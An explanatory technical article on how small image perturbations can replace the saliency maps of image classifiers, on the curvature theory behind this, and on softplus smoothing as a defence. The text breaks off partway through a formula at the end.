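# Smoothed activation functions as a defence of saliency maps against adversarial manipulation

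## Saliency maps, ReLU and softplus

A saliency map is an array of numbers, one for each input feature, that indicates how much each feature matters to a particular prediction by a neural network. For an image classifier, the features are pixels, and software usually displays the map as a heatmap that is brightest where the prediction depends most on the image. Many papers call it an explanation map or an attribution map. In their survey of the field, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe it as a vector that distributes credit or blame for a prediction among the input features. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) give the example of a network that predicts a medical condition from a scan, where a map could show the doctor which part of the scan led to the result.

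That use assumes that the map barely changes when the image barely changes. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that a hardly visible change to an image can replace its map with an arbitrary other one while the prediction stays the same. They attributed this largely to the curvature of the network's output function. Part of that curvature comes from the sharp bend in ReLU, the activation function that most image networks of the time used. They proposed replacing ReLU with softplus, a smoother function whose parameter β controls its smoothness.

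### The gradient map

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a score for each class, such as "dog" or "cat". The class with the highest score is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, usually turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one, but saliency methods often work with the scores before that step. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) preferred these scores when searching for images that maximise a class, because lowering the score for "cat" can be enough to raise the probability of "dog".

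The same paper brought the gradient map to deep image networks, and its argument starts from a case where the answer is obvious. Suppose an image has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂, and the score for "dog" is

S = 3x₁ − x₂ + 1.

Raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.3 to the score, while raising x₂ by the same amount subtracts 0.1. The natural map is the pair of weights, (3, −1), which is the same for every image. A deep network is not linear, but near any given image a linear function usually approximates it well, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score. The gradient map is the list of these derivatives, ∂S/∂x₁, ∂S/∂x₂ and so on, evaluated at that image. A large entry marks a pixel where a small change would change the score a lot.

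Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes all the derivatives in a single backward pass, so the map takes very little computation. A colour image has three derivatives per pixel, one for each channel. Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude of the three, while Dombrowski and colleagues in 2019 added up the absolute values. Both methods discard the sign, so the map shows how strongly a pixel affects the output but not in which direction.

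The neighbourhood in which the linear approximation holds can be very small. Take a second two-pixel classifier, this time with a bend in it:

S = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂.

At x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50 the first term is active, so S = 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.52 and the gradient map is (2, −1). If the pixel values are swapped, so that x₁ = 0.50 and x₂ = 0.51, the first term drops to zero, S = x₂ = 0.51, and the gradient map is (0, 1). The score changes by only 0.01, but the first pixel goes from twice the importance of the second to none. Both maps are correct, since each gives the true derivatives at its own point, but users who saw different maps would form very different ideas of the classifier.

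### Other kinds of map

Four other types of map recur in the experiments. *Gradient × input* multiplies the derivative for each pixel by that pixel's value. For a linear model, this gives each pixel's exact contribution to the score.

*Integrated gradients*, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, averages the output's derivative with respect to each pixel along a straight line from a neutral baseline, often a black image, to the actual input. It then multiplies each average by the difference between the pixel's value and its baseline value. Their motivating example is the one-input function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x). The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that, so the gradient at x = 2 is zero and the gradient map assigns zero to the only input. Along the path from a baseline of 0 to 2, the slope is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average slope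 is therefore ½, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the entries of the map add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline.

*Guided backpropagation*, which Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Striving for Simplicity*, changes the backward pass by setting the negative components of the signal to zero at each activation function. *Layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, redistributes the output score backwards, layer by layer, as relevance. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to their contributions, so the total stays constant down to the pixels.

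Gradient × input and integrated gradients use the network's true derivatives, whereas guided backpropagation and LRP use their own backward rules. A mathematical result about how fast the derivatives can change therefore does not automatically apply to guided backpropagation or LRP, even where experiments suggest that all four methods behave alike.

### ReLU and softplus

Each unit of a neural network forms a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the sum through an activation function. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, is the function max(0, x). Its slope is 0 for negative x and 1 for positive x, so it has no derivative at zero. In the backward pass, each ReLU therefore acts as a gate that lets the derivative through unchanged if the weighted sum was positive and blocks it if the sum was negative. The gradient map of a plain ReLU network stays exactly the same until a change to the image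 opens or closes a gate, and then it jumps. The second two-pixel classifier has one gate, and a large image network has millions.

Softplus with parameter β rounds off the corner:

softplus(x) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βx)).

The first derivative of softplus is 1/(1 + e^(−βx)), a sigmoid: an S-shaped curve that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 and passes through ½ at x = 0. The gate can therefore be partly open. If s is the value of this sigmoid, the second derivative of softplus is β · s · (1 − s). This is largest when s = ½, so the second derivative peaks at x = 0 with the value β/4. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, base part of their theory on these two bounds, 1 for the first derivative and β/4 for the second. ReLU has no comparable bound on its second derivative, because it is the limit of softplus as β goes to infinity, and β/4 goes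 to infinity with it.

Rounding off ReLU's corner makes softplus larger than ReLU at every x, by (1/β) ln(1 + e^(−β|x|)). This gap is largest at zero, where it equals ln 2 / β, and shrinks as x moves away from zero in either direction.

| β | Largest gap from ReLU (ln 2 / β) | Largest second derivative (β/4) | Width over which the slope rises from 0.1 to 0.9 (about 4.4/β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 4.4 |
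| 10 | 0.069 | 2.5 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 0.0069 | 25 | 0.044 |

*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) calls softplus a close approximation of ReLU and uses β = 1. With a gap of 0.69, that description is fair for units whose inputs run into the tens, but much less so for units whose inputs mostly lie within one or two of zero. The gaps can also build up with depth, because every softplus unit outputs more than ReLU would and the next layer multiplies the excess by its weights.

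The second two-pixel classifier shows both effects. With softplus in place of the max, its gradient map becomes (2s, 1 − 2s), where s is the sigmoid of β(x₁ − x₂). For β = 1000, the maps before and after swapping the pixel values are (2.00, −1.00) and (0.00, 1.00), the same as with ReLU to two decimals. For β = 10, they are (1.05, −0.05) and (0.95, 0.05), so the jump nearly disappears. But neither map is close to the corresponding ReLU map, and the score at the first image rises from 0.52 to 0.65.

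### Measuring how alike two maps are

Both papers by Dombrowski and colleagues use the same three measures of how much a saliency map has changed, or how well a defence has restored it.

The *Pearson correlation coefficient* (PCC) measures how closely the pixel values of the two maps follow a linear relation. It is 1 when the pattern is the same, 0 when there is no linear relation, and negative when one map tends to be bright where the other is dark. The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) slides a small window over both maps, compares the average, spread and co-variation of the values inside it, and averages the results over all windows. Identical maps score 1. The 2019 paper gives the range of PCC and SSIM as 0 to 1, though either can be negative. The *mean squared error* (MSE) is the average squared difference between corresponding pixels, so it is 0 for identical maps and larger for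 maps that are less alike.

PCC and SSIM are relative measures and MSE is an absolute one, and the relative ones are easier to interpret for saliency maps. Multiplying a whole map by ten doesn't change the relative importance of its pixels, so researchers fix the scale by convention before they display or compare maps. In both papers the entries of each map sum to one, so for an image of 224 by 224 pixels (50,176 in total) the average relevance is about 0.00002 per pixel. Suppose two such maps each spread their relevance evenly over a tenth of the image and have no highlighted pixel in common. They look completely different, but their MSE is about 0.000000008, which looks like near-perfect agreement to anyone without a reference value. The MSE would also change with the image size or the scaling convention, while their PCC is −0.11 at any scale. PCC has a weakness too, because it compares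 maps pixel by pixel. If a grainy map shifts sideways by a single pixel, it can lose most of its correlation with the original while looking much the same to the eye.

### Where the smooth function enters

Softplus can enter at two different points, and the literature does not always keep them apart.

The first is *post-hoc replacement*, which Dombrowski and colleagues proposed in 2019 under the name β-smoothing. To explain a trained ReLU network's prediction, the user makes a copy with the same weights, replaces each ReLU in the copy with a softplus with a small β, and computes the saliency map on the copy. The original network still makes every prediction, so its accuracy is unaffected and no retraining is needed.

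The second is *smooth training*, in which the network has softplus or another smooth activation from the start, and the same network produces both the prediction and the map. Dombrowski and colleagues used this approach in 2020 and explicitly contrasted it with their earlier proposal, in which softplus was not used in training.

With post-hoc replacement, the network that the map explains is not the network that predicts. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, have a measure for this kind of mismatch. They call the stand-in network a surrogate and define the *explanation gap* as the squared distance between the gradient map of the original and the gradient map of the surrogate, integrated over the data:

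G = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx,

where f is the original and f̃ the surrogate. If the map is the plain gradient of the predicting network itself, the two are the same function and the gap is zero. For the two-pixel classifier at the first image, with β = 10, the squared distance between (2, −1) and (1.05, −0.05) is about 1.8, against a squared length of 5 for the original map.

Stability alone is thus no evidence that a post-hoc map is good. As β approaches zero, the smoothed map of the two-pixel classifier approaches (1, 0) for every image. No attacker could change that map, but the user could not learn from it why a particular image received its score. The useful values of β lie between that extreme and ReLU, and have to be found by experiment.

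Smooth training removes the mismatch by construction when the map is the plain gradient. The map then belongs to the network that made the prediction, but it may still be hard to read or easy to manipulate. Smooth training also changes the predictor, which may reduce its accuracy, and anyone already using a ReLU network has to train a new one.

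## How a small change to an image replaces its saliency map

Since 2013 researchers have known that a change too small to see can make an image classifier predict the wrong class. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) looked for changes that alter the saliency map without changing the predicted class. The survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) treats this as the first adversarial attack on an explanation method.

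### Pushing the map away from where it was

Let I(x) be the map of image x, and δ the change to the image. The attacker looks for the δ that maximises

D(I(x), I(x + δ)),

where D measures how different two maps are. There are two constraints: no pixel value may change by more than a small number ε, and the predicted class must stay the same.

Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. The *top-k attack* lowers the share of relevance on the k pixels that initially had the most. The *mass-centre attack* moves the map's centre of mass as far as it can. Only the third attack specifies, roughly, what the new map should look like, by raising the share of relevance inside a region that the attacker picks. In one example, the relevance moved from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. All three attacks take up to 300 small steps. Each step shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that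 increases D, then cuts back any pixel that has moved by more than ε in total. The attacker keeps the image with the largest D among those that still have the original class.

The main test used 512 correctly classified photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection, and a compact network called SqueezeNet. As a baseline, the experimenters randomly raised or lowered each pixel's value by ε. With ε = 8, presumably on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, an average of less than 30% of the 1,000 most relevant pixels remained in the top 1,000, so the maps were partly unstable even without an attack. But this noise mostly reshuffled relevance locally and kept the map's overall shape, whereas the mass-centre attack moved the bright area elsewhere. Integrated gradients was the hardest map type to attack, though the attacks worked on it too.

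Changes this small are enough partly because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the score depends on a single weighted sum of the pixels, and the attacker moves every pixel by ε in the direction of its weight's sign. The sum then changes by ε times the total of the absolute weights. If a weight vector of length 1 is spread evenly over 100 pixels, each weight is 0.1 and the total is 10. Over 10,000 pixels, each weight is 0.01 and the total is 100, so the same ε changes the sum by ten times as much. This is consistent with the finding that CIFAR-10 images, which are 32 pixels on each side, were harder to attack than ImageNet photographs.

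In this one-sum model, the change that disturbs the map also changes the score. Ghorbani and colleagues found that in deeper networks, the direction in which the map changes fastest can be at right angles to the direction in which the score changes fastest. An attacker can then change the map a lot and the score very little.

It is less clear what the attack implies about saliency maps. Ghorbani and colleagues themselves held that the map is correct for both images and that the network is fragile. Dombrowski and colleagues objected in 2019 that the search fixes only the winning class. The rest of the output may therefore change considerably, and the new map may accurately show what the perturbation did. The earlier experiments reported no significant change in confidence, but the search does not enforce this. Confidence is also an insensitive measure, because a softmax probability close to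 1 hardly changes even when the underlying scores do.

### Replacing the map with a chosen one

Dombrowski and colleagues set themselves a harder task, which was to reproduce a particular target map pixel by pixel while holding the whole output nearly fixed. Write g(x) for the network's output over all classes, h(x) for the map and h_target for the map that the attacker wants. The manipulated input x_adv has to meet three conditions:

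1. The output stays approximately the same, g(x_adv) ≈ g(x).
2. The map is close to the target, h(x_adv) ≈ h_target.
3. The difference between x_adv and x is too small to notice.

The two-pixel classifier from the previous section, S = 2 · max(0, x₁ − x₂) + x₂, shows that all three can hold at once. At x₁ = 0.51 and x₂ = 0.50, the score is 0.52 and the gradient map is (2, −1). An attacker who wants the map (0, 1) can raise x₂ by 0.02, to 0.52. The max term is then zero, so the score equals x₂ and is still 0.52, and the map is exactly (0, 1).

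For a real network nobody can read such a solution off the formula, so the attacker searches for it by minimising a loss:

L = ‖h(x_adv) − h_target‖² + γ ‖g(x_adv) − g(x)‖².

The first term is the squared distance between the current map and the target map, and the second is the squared distance between the current output and the original output. The factor γ sets the weight of the second term relative to the first. In the main runs, the first term had a weight of 10¹¹ and the second 10⁶. The first weight is so much larger because the mean squared error between two maps is tiny even when they look completely different.

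The attacker searches by gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, but keeps the weights fixed and changes the pixels instead. At each step, the attacker computes the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, moves the pixels slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and clamps them to the permitted range so that the result is still a valid image.

The loss has no term for the third condition, that the change to the image be small. The change stays small because the search starts at the original image and takes small steps. The experimenters measured afterwards how much the image had changed, whereas the earlier attack guarantees a limit in advance by fixing ε.

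### Why the attacker needs softplus

Gradient descent on this loss requires the derivative of the map. The gradient map is itself a derivative, so its derivative is the second derivative of the output, which is zero almost everywhere for a ReLU network. In the two-pixel example, the squared distance between the map (2, −1) and the target (0, 1) is 8, and a tiny change to either pixel leaves it at 8. The target is only a short step away, but the derivative does not show which direction to take. The output term does have a usable derivative, but it only moves the image back towards its original output.

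The attacker therefore makes a copy of the network with softplus in place of ReLU and runs the search on the copy. With β = 10, the distance term in the example becomes 2.2 and has a slope, so raising x₂ by 0.001 lowers the term by about 0.02. Following that slope takes x₂ past x₁, where the map of the original ReLU classifier flips to the target. Ghorbani and colleagues had already used this substitution, as they mention in a footnote to their algorithm. In both papers the final test is on the original ReLU network, because success on the copy would not show that the attack works on the original.

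The choice of β involves a compromise. With a large β the copy closely resembles the original, but only gates that are already near their switching point contribute a usable slope. If the two pixels in the example are 0.2 apart, the slope of the distance term is about 15 for β = 10 and about 0.000003 for β = 100. With a small β the slope reaches further, but the search may optimise a map that the real network does not produce. Dombrowski and colleagues raised β during the search from 10 to 100 according to

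β(t) = 10 · 10^(t/T),

where t is the current step and T the total number of steps, so β is about 32 at the halfway point. They reported slightly better results with this schedule and called it inessential. For DenseNet-121 they went from 30 to 300, because at smaller values the softplus maps no longer resembled the ReLU maps. For LRP they left the schedule out, since its backward rules do not explicitly involve ReLU's second derivative.

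The attack and the defence thus use the same substitution, but with different values of β. The attacker finishes at β = 100, where the copy closely approximates the original network. Post-hoc replacement uses a β of about 1 so that the map no longer follows every bend of the original. This also gives the attacker a network with a usable second derivative, but in the paper that proposed the defence, direct attacks on smoothed maps were less successful than attacks on unsmoothed ones.

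### Results on undefended maps

The main experiment tested the attack on VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet, with 100 images for each of six map types. These were the gradient map, the four other types introduced earlier, and pattern attribution, which runs ordinary backpropagation after multiplying the weights by patterns learned from data. In each run, one test image was perturbed to match the saliency map of another, with both images chosen at random. In the paper's illustration, a photograph of a dog is given the saliency map of a cat. The search took 500 steps for integrated gradients and 1,500 for the other methods.

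Every image kept its class. The median length of the change in the output vector was around 10⁻³ for all six methods, so typically no class probability moved by much more than a tenth of a percentage point. This largely answers the objection to the earlier attack, because the output hardly changes, leaving little for the new map to reflect. In Dombrowski and colleagues' charts, the PCC between the manipulated map and its target lies roughly between 0.7 and 1, depending on the method and the image, so the match is close but not perfect. The PCC between the original and the manipulated image is around 0.99 or higher.

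The attack on the gradient map worked about as well on three other networks, ResNet-18, AlexNet and DenseNet-121, with 2,000 to 4,000 steps. The evidence from the second dataset, CIFAR-10, is thinner. It covers only LRP maps of a VGG-16 whose accuracy was about 92%, and the outcome is illustrated with two images, which show that the attack can work there but not how often it does.

The paper claims that an attacker can produce an *arbitrary* map. In the runs with 100 images, however, each target was the map of another photograph, so it was a map the network could produce naturally. The support for the wider claim is one striking example from a separate demonstration, in which the map became a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated".

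Sarpong and Commey restate the result even more strongly, saying that the change in the map can be made arbitrarily large. They give no proof, and the claim cannot be literally true for the gradient map of a fixed ReLU network. Such a network has finitely many linear pieces, and therefore finitely many gradient maps, so there is a limit to how much two maps can differ. The experiments do support the claim that the pattern of relevance can change almost completely.

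### Who could alter the input, and who is misled

In these attacks, the attacker changes the image's pixel values but not the network. (A supplier could instead alter the model's weights, which is a different attack.) To find the right change, the attacker must know the architecture, the weights and the type of map that the user will see. Baniecki and Biecek found that most published attacks on explanations assume a neural network as the target, for instance so that the attacker can use its gradients. The type of map also matters. In an example from their survey, an attack on guided backpropagation succeeded, but the average of three other types of map was much less affected.

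Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo (2025), in *eXIAA*, argue that such requirements have made the earlier attacks impractical, and propose one that needs only the model's predictions and maps. The attacker finds the class that the model ranks second for the image and takes a photograph that the model confidently assigns to that class. The attacker then uses the photograph's map to find its most relevant pixel values and blends them faintly into the original image. The attack takes one step and uses no derivatives. On ResNet-18 and a vision transformer, it changed the maps much more than random noise of comparable strength did. But the stronger blends in the experiment were quite visible. The attacker also cannot choose the new map, and precise control over it still seems to require access to the weights.

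The papers' examples come from medicine and credit. Ghorbani and colleagues describe a doctor who uses the map of a pathology image to decide where to take a biopsy. A manipulated map could lead the doctor to biopsy the wrong place even though the diagnosis of malignancy is correct, and the correct diagnosis would make the attack harder to detect. They do not say who would want to manipulate the map.

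The attacker does have a motive in the credit example that Dombrowski and colleagues gave in 2020. A loan applicant alters the input so that the decision appears to rest on features the lender is not allowed to use, and then contests the result. This would be difficult because an applicant would rarely have access to the weights of the lender's model. Credit models also tend to work on tables of figures such as income and debt, while these attacks were demonstrated on photographs, where the change can be spread across thousands of pixels.

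Whether the map deceives anyone depends on the person looking at it. Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), in *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, classify attacks by what the human can check: the input, the predicted class and the explanation. This section concerns the case where the class is right and the explanation is wrong. They argue that the attacker's strategy must account for the user's expertise and the explanation's purpose. An expert who sees the map highlight an empty corner of a scan may reject a correct prediction or distrust the map. A plausible but wrong map is more likely to pass, and only the targeted attack lets the attacker choose one.

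The evidence on how people react is indirect. Baniecki and Biecek's survey describes a study by Schneider and colleagues in which 140 crowdworkers judged whether a model had classified the sentiment of film reviews correctly. Manipulated explanations deceived many of them, but the study used text, and the experimenters altered the explanations directly instead of perturbing the inputs. In a study by Lakkaraju and Bastani, also covered in the survey, people trusted a model less when race or gender appeared in its explanation. This is closer to the credit case, since a dishonest loan applicant would be counting on that reaction.

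## Why curvature limits how far a map can change

A contour line on a hiking map joins points of equal height, and the steepest way uphill is always at right angles to it. If the uphill direction swings from north to east within a few paces along the line, the line must bend sharply there. Dombrowski and colleagues based their 2019 account of manipulated saliency maps on this geometry. Height corresponds to the network's output, and the uphill direction corresponds to the gradient map. The attacker wants to change the gradient map while keeping the output the same.

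### The surface of constant output

Let g(x) be the output for the predicted class of image x. The gradient map depends only on this number, so the argument can ignore the other classes. All images that share the output value c form a surface in the space of possible images:

S = {x : g(x) = c}.

The images that produce the same output form a surface S, which has d − 1 dimensions if an image has d pixel values. An attacker who keeps the output fixed moves the image along S. The output doesn't change along S, so its derivative in every direction within S is zero. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to S.

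A network with two units makes this easy to draw. Let

g = relu(a) + relu(b),

where a and b are coordinates along two perpendicular directions in the input space. Where a is positive and b is negative, the inputs with output 1 form the vertical line a = 1. Where both are positive, they form the sloping line a + b = 1. The two lines meet in a corner at (1, 0). The point P = (1, −0.07) lies just before the corner and Q = (0.93, 0.07) just after it. Both have output 1, but the gradient is (1, 0) at P and (1, 1) at Q. Its direction turns by 45 degrees between two points about 0.16 apart. Moving both points closer to the corner would shorten the distance as much as one likes without making the turn any smaller.

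Curvature is the angle through which the perpendicular turns per unit of distance. A circle of radius r has curvature 1/r everywhere, because the perpendicular turns through 2π over a circumference of 2πr. At a corner, the whole turn happens over zero distance, so the curvature is infinite.

A surface can bend by different amounts in different directions. A cylinder of radius r has curvature 1/r around its circumference and zero along its length. These two values are its *principal curvatures*. In general, a surface of d − 1 dimensions has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, along directions at right angles to one another. They are the eigenvalues of the Weingarten map, which takes a direction within the surface and returns the rate at which the perpendicular turns when one moves that way. The largest in absolute value, |λ_max|, is the fastest rate at which the perpendicular can turn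 in any direction.

### The theorem of 2019

Dombrowski and colleagues first scale the gradient to length 1, which leaves the relative importance of the pixels unchanged:

n(x) = ∇g(x) / ‖∇g(x)‖.

Let p be the original image and p₀ a nearby image on the same surface. For a network with softplus activations, their Theorem 1 is

‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ_max| · d_S(p, p₀) ≤ βC · d_S(p, p₀).

Here d_S is the length of the shortest path along the surface from p to p₀, |λ_max| is the largest principal curvature in the neighbourhood, and C is a constant that depends on the network's weights.

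The left inequality holds for any smooth surface. If the perpendicular turns by at most |λ_max| per unit of distance, its total change is at most |λ_max| times the distance.

The right inequality is specific to softplus networks. Its proof uses the input Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels. The size of this matrix is at most β times a constant C̃ built from the sizes of the weight matrices. The principal curvatures are, up to sign, the eigenvalues of the Hessian restricted to directions tangent to the surface, divided by the length of the gradient. If the gradient has length at least c > 0 everywhere, every principal curvature is at most βC̃/c, so C = C̃/c.

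The division by c is needed because a small step can greatly change the direction of a short gradient. Take a round hill whose height at distance r from the summit is 1 − r²/2. Its second derivatives are the same everywhere, but its contour lines are circles of curvature 1/r, which grows without limit towards the summit. At r = 0.01, walking about 0.03 around the summit reverses the uphill direction. An image where the output is nearly flat is like a point close to the summit. There c is tiny, so C is huge and the theorem allows almost any change in the normalised map.

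The theorem also uses distance along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues point out that this can be much longer than the straight-line distance between two images. If the surface is folded, two images can be nearly identical pixel by pixel but far apart along the surface, so their maps can differ drastically even where the curvature is moderate.

### A bound that does not need constant output

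In their 2020 preprint, which the journal *Pattern Recognition* published in 2022, Dombrowski and colleagues gave a simpler and more general argument. The Hessian is the rate of change of the gradient map, so the total change in the map between x and x_adv is the sum of the Hessian's effects along a path that joins them. If the size of the Hessian is nowhere more than H*, then

‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖ ≤ H* · ℓ,

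where h is now the gradient map without normalisation and ℓ is the length of the path.

The bound holds for any path between the two images, including one that leaves the surface of constant output. For a straight line, ℓ is the ordinary distance between the images, so a folded surface adds no danger if H* holds everywhere. The bound also applies when the output changes a little, as it does in a real attack.

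When the activations are replaced post hoc, an attacker who holds the original network's output constant may still change the output of the softplus copy. The original and manipulated images then lie on different surfaces of constant output in the copy. The 2019 theorem does not cover this case, but the later argument does.

It remains to find H*. Dombrowski and colleagues measure the Hessian by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For a fully connected network with L layers and weight matrices W₁ to W_L, they prove that

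‖H‖_F ≤ ∑ₘ (‖W₁‖² ⋯ ‖Wₘ‖² · ‖Wₘ₊₁‖ ⋯ ‖W_L‖) · Σ₁^(L+m−2) · Σ₂,

where the sum runs over the layers m = 1 to L, all norms are Frobenius norms, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the largest absolute values of the activation function's first and second derivatives.

Each term in the sum covers the gates of one layer, which open or close gradually as the image changes. The speed at which a gate in layer m moves depends on Σ₂ and on how strongly the image affects the unit's weighted sum, which involves the weights of layers 1 to m. The effect of that movement on the saliency map depends on the weights of all the layers, 1 to L. The weights up to layer m therefore appear twice in the term, and the later ones once.

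For softplus, Σ₁ = 1 and Σ₂ = β/4, so for fixed weights the bound is proportional to β. The 2019 proof leaves out the factor of ¼, which makes its bound four times looser. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) attributes the benefit of softplus to its having smaller maximum first and second derivatives than ReLU. Only the second derivative makes the difference, because ReLU's slope also never exceeds 1.

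Both papers develop their theory for the gradient map, but the argument extends to other maps that use true derivatives. When integrated gradients uses the same baseline for two images, the points a fraction t of the way from the baseline to each image are only t times as far apart as the images. The averaged gradient can therefore change by at most half of H* · ℓ. The map also changes slightly because the pixel values that multiply this average differ between the images. This fits the earlier finding that integrated gradients was the hardest map type to attack, though a smaller limit on the change does not by itself prove that attacks are harder.

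*Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) expresses the same idea as a Lipschitz condition, which requires that, within a given radius of an image, the map change by no more than λ times the change in the image. Sarpong and Commey describe enforcing such a condition as the mathematical fix for manipulation. Wang and colleagues estimate the largest change in the gradient map within a radius δ as δ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at the image. Their theorem states this as a first-order approximation. It is much easier to compute than a maximum over the neighbourhood, but it is accurate only if the Hessian barely varies nearby.

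### The two-unit network with softplus

In the two-unit network, softplus smooths the corner, so the b-component of the gradient is 1/(1 + e^(−βb)) and changes by tanh(0.035β) between P and Q. The figures below illustrate this change and are calculated from these formulas, not measured in an experiment.

| Activation | Gradient at P | Gradient at Q | Change in the b-component | Output at P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
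| ReLU | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Softplus, β = 100 | (1.00, 0.00) | (1.00, 1.00) | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| Softplus, β = 10 | (1.00, 0.33) | (1.00, 0.67) | 0.34 | 1.04 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | (0.73, 0.48) | (0.72, 0.52) | 0.035 | 1.97 |

At β = 100 the smoothing has almost no effect, because the rounded part of the corner is narrower than the gap between P and Q. At β = 10 about a third of the jump remains. At β = 1 the gradient map is nearly the same at both points, but the output has almost doubled. The outputs at P and Q also now differ slightly (1.97 and 1.99), so the two points lie on different surfaces, a case that only the later argument covers.

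The limit from the 2019 theorem is close to the actual change at β = 10 but far above it at β = 100. At β = 10, the largest curvature on the way from P to Q is about 1.9 and the distance along the surface is about 0.157, so the theorem's left inequality allows the normalised map to change by at most 0.30. The actual change is 0.27. At β = 100, the same calculation allows a change of 3.2, while the actual change is 0.76. Normalised maps have length 1 and can never be more than 2 apart, so a limit of 3.2 excludes no possible change.

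In this example, the estimate by Wang and colleagues is accurate at β = 10 but not at β = 100. The estimate multiplies the largest eigenvalue at P by the distance to Q. At β = 10 it predicts a change of 0.35, close to the true 0.34. At β = 100 it predicts 0.014, but the true change is 0.998, because P is on an almost flat stretch of the network and the second derivatives there don't reflect the bend between P and Q. An estimate based only on the curvature at the image itself can therefore make a barely smoothed network appear safe.

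### Counting kinks in a ReLU network

For ReLU, the bound on the Hessian is infinite, but the gradient map jumps by only a finite amount at each kink, a point where some unit's weighted sum passes through zero. In an appendix to the later paper, Dombrowski and colleagues handle this by treating ReLU's second derivative as a Dirac delta, an idealised spike at zero with no width and an area of one. The Hessian then has no ordinary value at a kink, but it can still be summed along a path, and each spike adds a finite jump to the gradient.

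The paper demonstrates the method on the two-unit network above, rotated by 45 degrees, using a path that crosses two kinks. The path starts where only one unit is active, passes through the region where both are active, and ends where only the other is. The gradient's jumps at the two kinks add up to exactly the difference between the gradients at the two ends of the path.

For any fully connected ReLU network and any path of constant output, their second theorem is

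‖h(x) − h(x_adv)‖² ≤ K · ‖W₁‖² ‖W₂‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖²,

where K is the number of kinks that the path crosses. They conclude that weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, provably improves the robustness of ReLU networks too.

The limit on how far the map can change depends on the product of weights, not on how many kinks lie on the path between two images. The gradient of a ReLU network is a sum over all routes from a pixel to the output. Each route contributes the product of its weights if all its gates are open, and nothing otherwise. Between any two images, however far apart, a route's contribution can only appear, disappear or stay the same. Even if every route changed in the least favourable way, the squared change in the map could not exceed ‖W₁‖² ‖W₂‖² ⋯ ‖W_L‖², which is also the theorem's limit for a single kink.

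Smaller weights lower the limit on how much a ReLU network's saliency map can change, but the map can still jump between two almost identical images because that limit does not depend on the distance between them. With softplus and a finite β, the limit shrinks to zero as the images get closer. Reducing the weights cannot give a ReLU network this property as long as it has any kinks.

### What an upper limit does not prove

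A large bound does not mean that an attack is possible. Replace the two-unit network by

g = softplus(a) − softplus(−a).

The two terms combine to give exactly a, for every β. This network is linear, so its gradient map is the same for every input and nobody can manipulate it. Yet its weight matrices have the same Frobenius norms as those of the first two-unit network, so the layer formula gives both networks the same bound, which grows without limit as β increases. The formula depends only on the sizes of the weights, so its bound is the same whether or not the bends of different units cancel.

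A smaller β does not make the maps more alike for every pair of images. In the first two-unit network, with a near 1, moving b from −0.5 to −0.3 leaves the ReLU gradient map unchanged because both points are well below the kink, but it changes the b-component of the softplus map by 0.11 at β = 5. Smoothing lowers the peak curvature by spreading the bend over a wider area, so some images that were in regions without curvature now lie on the bend. In the 2019 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that smaller values of β provably increase robustness, but they proved only that the worst case allowed by the bound becomes less bad.

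A given β is provably safe only if the bound is smaller than the change an attacker needs. A normalised map perpendicular to the original is about 1.4 away from it, so βC times the distance would have to stay below 1.4. This is difficult in deep networks because the weight norms multiply. If every layer has a Frobenius norm of 2, the formula for the Hessian gives 6β for two layers and 2,016β for six. The distance can also be large, since a change of 0.01 in each of the 150,528 colour values of a 224-by-224 image has a length of 3.9.

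Part of this growth comes from the choice of norm. The Hessian's spectral norm, which is the most it can stretch a unit vector, limits how much the map can change. The Frobenius norm is never smaller and can be up to √d times larger for d pixel values, or about 388 times for such an image. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) uses the spectral norm for this reason.

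They also address the problem of scale. Dividing a network's output by ten divides both its gradient and its Hessian by ten. The displayed map does not change, because the software rescales it anyway, but the bound from the later paper falls tenfold. A smaller Hessian may therefore mean only that the whole map has shrunk. Srinivas and colleagues divide the Hessian's spectral norm by the length of the gradient and call the result the *normalised curvature*:

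C(x) = ‖H(x)‖ / (‖∇f(x)‖ + ε),

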